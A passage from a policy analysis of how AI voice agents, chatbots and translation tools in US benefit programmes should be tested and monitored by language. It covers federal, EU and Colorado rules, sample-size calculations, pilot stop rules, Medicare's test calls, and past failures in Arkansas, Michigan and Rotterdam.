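Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document their compliance with the rules, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. They must publish summaries of waivers and of decisions to remove a system from the list of those presumed to be high-impact. The memo does not give the public any rights, so a claimant could not use it to sue an agency for skipping a test.

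The memo's definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so it probably would not cover Arkansas's care formula or most of what Michigan's fraud software did, even if a federal agency had run them. Both systems did more documented harm than any chatbot described so far.

It is harder to tell whether the testing rules cover the Social Security Administration's telephone agent. An agent that recites prepared answers does not decide claims, so the agency could reasonably argue that its output is not the principal basis for any decision. But the presumed list includes the "ability to apply for" critical benefits, and a wrong answer about eligibility can stop a caller from applying. According to the memo, risks can also arise when AI silently fails to act, and a voice agent that drops a call could be an example. The stronger reason to test the agent, whatever its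 class, is the harm an error could do.

### What reaches the states

M-25-21 applies to the federal executive branch, not to state governments. In 2024 USDA and HHS each published advice for states on using AI in benefit programmes, but that advice followed from a Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

If a state replaces its SNAP phone menu with a voice agent, M-25-21 does not apply because the state is not a federal agency. Section 1557 does not apply either, because SNAP is not a health programme. Title VI applies, but USDA no longer treats an unintended gap in performance as a violation. SNAP's interview rules protect applicants who reach the interview, but not an applicant whom the voice agent fails to understand when she calls to reschedule it.

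A state could close this gap itself, for example by requiring the vendor in its contract to provide results for each language. It would not need access to the vendor's code. OMB suggests that federal agencies send requests to a system and study the outputs, and this method works just as well for a state.

### The European Union and Colorado

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring test results by group. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers must test these systems before release against measures they set in advance. The instructions they provide must state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for the specific groups it is meant for. Public bodies must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it.

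The Act does not define any of these groups by language, and a chatbot that only explains the rules would not normally count as high-risk. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

Colorado's AI law, as legislators passed it in 2024, required organisations that used AI for important decisions, including decisions about essential government services, to take reasonable care to prevent it from unlawfully disadvantaging people on protected grounds. These grounds explicitly included limited proficiency in English. Organisations also had to assess each system's impact every year. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before any of these duties took effect.

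### Inventories and company disclosures

Federal agencies must list their AI systems in a yearly inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells them to include systems that are in development, being piloted, in use or retired, as well as AI that a vendor has built into another product. This makes it harder for an agency to overlook a tool it bought as part of a phone system. A list of systems does not show how well they work, though, and M-25-21 requires agencies to document their impact assessments but not to publish them.

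An agency might hope to learn about a product's weaknesses from the company that sells it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested how much companies disclose. American securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks. The researchers matched incidents in which AI caused harm with the filings of the companies that built or used the systems. They used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses, and checked samples by hand.

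Company filings from both before and after the event were available for 1,901 incidents. In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

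The method favored the companies because a general sentence about a type of risk counted as disclosure even if it did not mention the product. Even when a warning about any AI harm counted, 26% of the incidents were undisclosed. But the study measured only what companies tell investors. It did not cover what they tell government customers or test whether they followed safety rules. It also included only incidents that had reached a public database, where a case such as someone missing an interview because of a misheard street name will rarely appear.

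Publishing results might push developers to improve their systems as well as warn buyers. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records to investors. In another study they cite, AI developers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. These examples support publishing results by language, although neither involved a benefit agency. In the European Union, developers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to regulators but not to the public.

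### Cost, delay and fewer languages

A basic test need not be expensive, though cost is the first objection critics raise to stricter rules. The Justice Department argues that extensive translation strains resources, and OMB wants agencies to remove "bureaucratic bottlenecks" that slow the adoption of AI. But if a bilingual employee takes two minutes to write and label each request, 300 requests take ten hours per language. A test of that size would be enough to detect a gap as large as the 23 points between English and Swahili in Yao and colleagues' experiment, though probably not the 6-point gap for Spanish. Finding the employee may be harder than paying for the time, especially in languages where interpreters are already scarce.

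Delay can also cause harm. If an agency must test every language before it launches a service, Spanish speakers may face months more of long hold times because the Khmer test is not ready. The agency could avoid this by launching the service in the languages that have passed and sending other callers to an interpreter. M-25-21's exemption for pilots also allows a small trial before full testing, though people who speak little English may not understand the notice that they can opt out.

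The most serious objection is that a testing requirement could leave people with less help. If a state has to prove that its chatbot works in each language it offers, it may decide to offer only English and Spanish. This is less likely where the state has a separate duty to serve speakers of other languages. Under Section 1557, a Medicaid agency that drops a poor Somali translation must still take reasonable steps to help Somali speakers in another way. SNAP and unemployment offices now face less federal pressure to do so.

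Requiring the state to publish test results, without setting a minimum score, would reduce this risk. The state could keep an imperfect Somali service that was better than nothing, as long as it told people about the errors and gave them a way to reach an interpreter. It would have less reason to drop the language, and community organisations would know where callers needed help. Publishing results would not be enough for denials and deadlines, because a published error rate does not help a person who acts on a wrong date. Requiring human review in those cases, as Section 1557 does, is safer, even if it costs more.

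## How errors add up, and which tests would have found them

The error rate of a single tool does not show how many people will lose a benefit, because a claim passes through several tools and employees. Suppose an applicant has to get through five steps: make herself understood on the phone, get a correct answer about the rules, submit the form and documents, complete the interview, and act on the notice. If each step works for 98% of people, and failures at different steps are independent, about 90% of applicants finish (0.98^5). If each step works for 93%, about 70% finish, so a gap of 5 percentage points at each step becomes a gap of about 20 points by the end.

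Real claims are messier, since some people skip a step and some failures only delay the benefit. The total also changes a good deal if the same people keep failing, if staff can put a failure right, or if nobody notices it:

| Assumptions (illustration) | Share who finish all five steps |
|---|---|
| 98% succeed at each step | 90% |
| 93% succeed at each step | 70% |
| 93% succeed on average, but one person in ten succeeds only half the time | 81% |
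| 93% succeed, and staff put right 80% of failures | 93% |
| 93% succeed, half of the failures go unnoticed, and staff put right 80% of the others | 81% |

Where staff can help, the chance of getting through a step is:

chance without help + chance of failure × share of failures noticed × share of those put right

If half of the failures go unnoticed, this is 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 95.8% per step.

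### When the same people keep failing

More people finish when failures fall mostly on one group than when they are spread evenly, but that group has almost no chance. Take the example of 1,000 applicants where one in ten succeeds only half the time at each step. About three of those 100 people finish, compared with 804 of the other 900. Trying again helps someone whose call failed because of a noisy line, but it helps a man with severe aphasia much less if the software mishears him on every call.

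*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) mathematically defines "systemic failures", in which every system a person deals with fails them, and extends the definition to groups. An agency can look for these failures by linking its records. If 7% of applicants fail on the phone and 7% fail at the interview, about 5 in 1,000 should fail at both by chance. If 40 in 1,000 do, the failures are concentrated on the same people. This is more likely when an agency uses the same company's speech recognition for both steps.

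### When a person can step in

Staff can fix a failure only if the applicant can reach them. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, studied Missouri's SNAP call centre, where nearly half of all denials were procedural, issued because applicants could not complete the interview. Some applicants rang ten to twenty times. A court ruled that the state had violated applicants' right to a fair procedure.

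Callers gave up on 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. SNAP applicants have nowhere else to go, so they ring again and lengthen the queue. The usual formula for staffing a call centre leaves this out because it assumes that callers who hang up don't ring back. If every applicant kept calling until they got through, with the same 32% chance of giving up on each call, 1,000 applicants would make about 1,470 calls. A voice agent that fails some of its callers could lengthen the queue in the same way, leaving staff less time to help callers.

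Missouri had 200 to 300 employees for all its calls and interviews, and estimated that it needed more than 400 for interview calls alone. Daw and colleagues calculate that it could get the same improvement with fewer new employees if it also shortened calls or renewed claims less often. However, the 2027 rules make renewals more frequent. Letting applicants choose when to call for their interview is more promising, and raised approvals by 6% in a Los Angeles field experiment that the researchers cite.

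A failure late in the process is also harder to fix. In another study they cite, people whose renewal interviews came later had less time to rebook and were less likely to keep their benefits, even if they were eligible.

### Failures that nobody reports

A dropped call is a visible failure, because the caller knows about it at once and the phone system can log it. A wrong date in a notice is a silent one, since neither the claimant nor the agency may realise until the deadline has passed. Someone who gives up knows what went wrong, but the agency may see only an incomplete application. Most of the failures in the earlier cases were at least partly silent:

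| Case | Typical failure | Does the claimant notice? | What the agency records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Wrong street or missing "not" | Rarely | A fluent transcript |
| Social Security's telephone agent | Answer about the wrong programme | Sometimes | A caller served |
| Chatbots | Wrong rule or missing deadline | Rarely | A question answered |
| Machine-translated notices | Changed or missing instruction | Rarely | A notice sent |
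| Caseworkers with a chatbot | Wrong suggestion accepted | Rarely | Advice from a trained person |
| Arkansas's care formula | Too few hours of care | Yes, but not the cause | A completed assessment |
| Michigan's fraud software | False finding of fraud | Often too late | An unanswered questionnaire |
| Florida's Medicaid line | Disconnected call | Yes | An unfinished renewal |
| Rotterdam's fraud model | Needless investigation | Yes, but not the cause | A high-risk case |

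Complaints are therefore a poor measure of how often a tool fails. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. About 63% contained a failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. A monitoring system that relied on complaints and corrections would have caught 12% of the failures.

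When newer models answered a sample of 2,000 of the same requests, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The exact share may not apply to a benefits office, because many of the original users sent one message and left, which gave them little chance to complain. In longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. The researchers found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see that it is wrong, but a claimant who asks about a deadline can't check the answer that way.

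### How an average hides a failing group

Suppose 4% of callers face a 30% error rate and the rest face 5%. The overall rate is 0.04 × 30% + 0.96 × 5%, or 6%. Of 10,000 callers, 400 belong to the smaller group and 120 of them get a wrong result, but a manager who sees only the overall rate has little reason to look further.

The overall error rate can even fall while the smaller group's rises. If an update cuts the larger group's error rate from 5% to 4% but raises the smaller group's from 30% to 50%, the overall rate falls to 5.8%. A random sample of 300 calls would include only about 12 from the smaller group, which is too few to help much, so an agency has to sample each group separately.

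*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) shows that an overall success rate can hide a much lower rate in one language. It describes software that sorted news articles in African languages. For each article, the software produced a list of possible labels, and the researchers set one threshold for all languages so that the list would contain the right label 90% of the time. The list contained the right label for 90.2% of articles overall, but for only 77.5% of those in Somali, compared with 96.4% in Nigerian Pidgin. Setting a separate threshold for each language brought every language to between 89% and 91%, but the software then passed 10.1% of articles to a person, up from 6.6%.

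However, a system can be equally accurate across languages and still treat their speakers unequally. When Yao and colleagues applied the same method to OpenAI's classifier, every language reached its accuracy target on average, but the share of requests handled automatically became less equal. English's lead over the language with the lowest share grew from 30 to 51 percentage points, partly because the classifier rounds its probabilities.

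### How many cases a test needs

The size of a test depends on the size of the gap it has to find. A common standard is that the test should detect a real gap 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. If the error rates in the two groups are *p* and *q*, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

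| Error rates to tell apart | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 30% | about 35 |
| 5% and 15% | about 140 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 5% and 7% | about 2,200 |

A small test can therefore find a very large gap, but finding a modest one takes a much larger test. The formula is only approximate for the smallest samples.

Paired tests, which run the same request in both languages, can require fewer cases. To tell a 5% failure rate from a 10% one, an agency might need as few as 155 pairs if every request that fails in English also fails in Vietnamese, or about 440 if failures in the two languages are unrelated.

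The cases should also come from many different people, because ten calls from one speaker mostly repeat information about that speaker's voice. If each person contributes ten calls and their results are moderately alike (a correlation of 0.2), the agency needs about 1,200 calls to learn as much as it would from 430 people calling once each. Mei and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis of aphasia by treating clips from the same speaker as related.

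A tool that makes no serious errors in 300 test cases could still have a serious error rate close to 1%, because a tool with that rate would make none in 300 cases about 5% of the time (0.99^300). On a phone line that takes 100,000 calls a year, a 1% rate would mean about 1,000 calls with a serious error.

The opposite mistake is to read too much into one bad result among many. A state that tests 20 languages will on average find one that appears worse than English by chance, even if the system works equally well in all of them. Yao and colleagues guarded against this by widening the margins of error so that all 50 of their comparisons with English would hold simultaneously.

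Setting a confidence threshold takes even more data, and the most where the software performs worst. To be 90% confident that no more than 5% of the automatic answers are wrong, an agency needs at least 45 automatic answers with no errors (0.95^45 ≈ 0.10). At the coverage OpenAI's classifier had in the main experiment, getting 45 automatic answers takes about 76 labelled requests in English and 125 in Swahili.

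In practice there will be some errors, so the number is higher. Yao and colleagues could approve a threshold in 2% to 30% of trials with 150 labelled requests per language, and in 18% to 87% with 500, depending on the classifier. When they skipped this check and chose a threshold that had kept errors within 5% in the sample, errors on new requests exceeded 5% about half the time, even with 500 labels.

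### Languages with few speakers

A state may never collect 430 requests in Khmer. If it grouped Khmer with Vietnamese as "Asian languages", the average would again hide differences between them, since OpenAI's classifier handled far fewer commands automatically in Khmer than in Vietnamese.

States could share the work, because they all run the same programmes. If ten states each contributed 43 Khmer requests, all ten would have a full test. Each state would need to adjust the questions to its own rules, but could reuse recordings of names, dates and amounts with little change.

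Even 30 test cases give a 96% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects one person in ten. After launch, if only 60 Khmer speakers call in a year, a bilingual employee can listen to every call. Tests on machine-made translations or accents can provide an early warning, but a good result is weak evidence, as the tests of African American English showed. If the agency has no real test material for a language, it should leave the tool off for that language and send callers straight to an interpreter.

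### Testing each tool

The agency's own callers are the best source of speech and text for testing, partly because suitable public recordings are scarce. Metzger and colleagues listed 39 collections of accented English but used four. Some of the others did not identify the speakers' accents, and some had no native speakers for comparison. Testing Social Security's telephone agent on speech from the agency's callers before it took over the line would have shown whether people with aphasia or a Vietnamese accent needed an alternative to it.

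Mei and colleagues have published a method for testing speech recognition by group. They ask people in the group what a correct transcript should look like, report results for subgroups, and use several measures of error. To rule out other explanations for the gap in errors between speakers with aphasia and other speakers, they also compared 1,224 clips from each group, balanced by age, education, background noise, number of words and other factors, and the gap remained.

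A benefits agency should count errors in names, dates, amounts and negations separately. Testers can read out sentences that each contain one such item and check only that item. This would have exposed the problem with San Francisco street names even if the overall error rate looked acceptable. The same check works for translated notices and could have caught the Virginia page where "not required" became "not necessary".

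A paired test could have led Rotterdam to change its fraud model before anyone faced an investigation. The city had the model and data from the start, so it could have compared results for good and poor Dutch, as the journalists did later. Arkansas could have changed a single answer on an assessment to see how sharply the hours of care fell. An agency could find out which chatbots leave out deadlines in Spanish by asking each one the same questions in English and Spanish.

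Software that passes uncertain requests to staff needs to be tested at the confidence threshold the agency will use. In a smaller experiment with 150 commands, Yao and colleagues found 9 languages with detectably lower coverage than English at a threshold of 0.7, 23 at 0.9 and 35 at 0.95. A state that tested at 0.7 and then raised the threshold as a precaution could create a gap that its test had not shown.

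Trials with staff should include deliberate mistakes, as the trial by Gosciak and colleagues did. Because the researchers chose the suggestions themselves, their results remain useful when a better chatbot comes out. Michigan could have used the same design by giving its investigators a set of suspected fraud cases that included honest claimants. If the investigators had cleared hardly any of the honest claimants, the agency would have learned that the investigators' yes-or-no rules were no safeguard. States that rely on staff to review translated statements should include in their trials some statements in languages the staff cannot read.

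### Testing whole claims

The easiest way to test a rules system is to work out some cases by hand. In Arkansas, a software fault involving diabetes disadvantaged about 19% of people in the programme. A random sample of 15 cases would have had a 96% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.81^15), though the tester would have needed to understand the formula to recognise the fault. In Michigan, one invented claim might have been enough. A tester could have entered a claimant who worked for only part of a quarter and seen the software flag her truthful reports.

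Other faults appear only when information passes from one tool to the next. To find them, testers can pose as claimants in a test copy of the system and take a claim from the first call to the final notice. Each tester works from a sheet of facts, such as the claimant's surname, address, last week's pay and whether she worked. At the end, the agency compares the notice with the sheet and asks someone who reads the notice's language what they would do next and by when. Asking this in Michigan would probably have revealed how confusing the two fraud notices were. Thirty test claims per language would be a good start.

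The agency can then run the new system beside the old one for a few months without letting it affect anyone. If Arkansas had run its formula on current assessments while nurses still set the hours, it would have seen that nearly half the people would lose care. It could then have reviewed the largest cuts one by one.

This kind of parallel run cannot replace a live trial. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Requirement to Conduct Live Pilot Test in SNAP System Implementations* (2016) does not accept it as a pilot, because the old system still handles the data exchange with the payment system. A parallel run also cannot show whether people understand the new notices, because nobody receives them.

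### Pilots and stop rules

SNAP already has a demanding procedure for testing new eligibility and payment systems. A state must run the full system in one area, with all of that area's cases, until it works routinely, which usually takes at least three months. Federal officials must approve the results before the state expands the system, or the state risks losing federal funding for it. The test plan must include criteria for going ahead or stopping, according to the Food and Nutrition Service's *Testing Rule Synopsis* (2013).

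The Food and Nutrition Service's *FNS SNAP Eligibility System Go Live Requirements* requires a state to name the people who can order a return to the old system, draw valid samples of both denials and approvals, and report what share of notices in the pilot area were accurate. It sets no minimum for that share, although several reports to the federal government must be accurate 95% of the time. The pilot must reflect the state's mix of case types, but the document doesn't mention languages. A voice agent or translation tool that a state adds to an existing system might not count as a new eligibility system.

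A state could use the same procedure for these tools and also report results by language. Starting in small counties, as Amanda Renteria suggested to Axios, would limit the number of people at risk, but the state should choose counties for the languages people speak there, even if one is somewhat larger. It also needs to compare them with similar counties that don't use the tool, because the stricter rules in 2027 will reduce enrolment everywhere.

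The state should write the stop rule before the pilot begins, before anyone has a reason to defend the tool. Suppose that 10% of renewals normally end in a procedural denial and that 100 Vietnamese speakers renew during the pilot. A rule to stop at 17 denials would halt a harmless tool about 2% of the time and catch a doubling of the denial rate about 81% of the time. If the state applied the rule to a new group of 100 every month for six months, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise to about 12%. That risk seems acceptable, since a false alarm means a delay of a few weeks and a missed problem can leave families without money for food.

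How well a rule for stopping a tool works depends on what it counts. In Arkansas, a limit on the number of people who lost more than a quarter of their care would have worked better than a limit on the fall in average hours of care. Some errors should stop a tool after a single case, such as an invented statement in a claimant's file or a wrong deadline in a standard letter.

In Michigan, even a short pilot with a manual check would probably have exposed the problem. The state later reversed 70% of the fraud findings it reviewed. At that rate, if staff had independently checked the first 20 findings, they could have expected about 14 to be wrong.

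### Medicare's test calls by language

At least one large agency already tests phone lines by language. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people and some disabled people. It hires an outside firm to call the private insurers that sell Medicare plans. CMS's *2022 Part C and Part D Call Center Monitoring* (2021) lists calls in English, Spanish, Cantonese, Mandarin, Vietnamese, French and Tagalog, as well as calls by text telephone, a device for people who are deaf or have a speech disability.

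In CMS's test, a call in another language succeeds only if the caller can start asking questions through an interpreter within eight minutes of reaching an employee. The caller then asks three questions, with seven minutes for each, and CMS scores the accuracy of the answers. If the phone menu is only in English, a caller testing Vietnamese presses nothing, because a real caller who knew no English might do the same. An offer to call back does not count as success, so the Social Security Administration could not have counted its callbacks as a wait of zero under this standard.

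CMS uses the share of successful calls in the public star ratings of insurers, which gives them a reason to improve. In a separate test of waiting times, CMS sets limits of two minutes on hold and 5% of calls disconnected. Florida's Medicaid line would fail that test, since it cut off 45% of Spanish test calls in the latest round. LanguageLine, an interpreting company, says the language tests take place every year.

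CMS's test covers seven languages but omits rarer ones. Its accuracy score excludes insurers that offer only special needs plans, although those plans serve some of the sickest and poorest members. The test also evaluates human employees, so a version for voice agents would have to add accents and speech disabilities. Still, CMS already has the scripts and contractors, and it could extend the test to state Medicaid lines. No state appears to have published comparable results for a benefits voice agent.

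### What to watch after launch

Tests before launch cannot find problems that arise later. Congress may change a rule, or the supplier may replace the model behind a phone line. Speech recognition developers may not check a new release on less common accents. An agency should therefore keep its own test recordings private, require the supplier to announce each update, and rerun the recordings before accepting the update. CMS similarly advises insurers to retest their text telephones after any change to the phone system.

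Each month, the agency should publish dropped calls, referrals to staff and procedural denials for each language. Bilingual employees should listen to a sample of recordings, because a wrong transcript can look normal. They should also phone some of the people who gave up. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found that callers abandoned the helpline queue after waiting an average of 26 minutes in October 2024 and 38 minutes in March 2025, but the published waiting times excluded those calls.

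Appeals also reveal errors, but only a few of them. Daw and colleagues cite the legal scholar Mashaw, who argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's mistakes and that fairness depends on how the whole system performs. In Michigan, the agency resolved only about 7% of fraud cases through appeals. At that rate, 20 successful appeals over the same fault could mean nearly 300 wrong decisions. When someone wins an appeal because of a software error, the agency should look for everyone else the error affected and correct their cases without waiting for them to appeal.

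Outsiders should also check the results, since an agency may not want to find its own failures. They can learn a good deal without special access. Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff called the Social Security Administration every hour and found that waits were 100 minutes and only half of the calls reached a person. However, test callers have to invent their questions, a drawback Daw and colleagues note in the tax authority's earlier use of them. An auditor with access to real recordings and denied claims could check whether the invented calls resemble the ones that go wrong.

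An audit can also consider objections that accuracy tests cannot settle, such as the Amsterdam Participation Council's view that the city's fraud model was disproportionate. An agency should ask the people affected about such objections before it pays for the rest of the tests.
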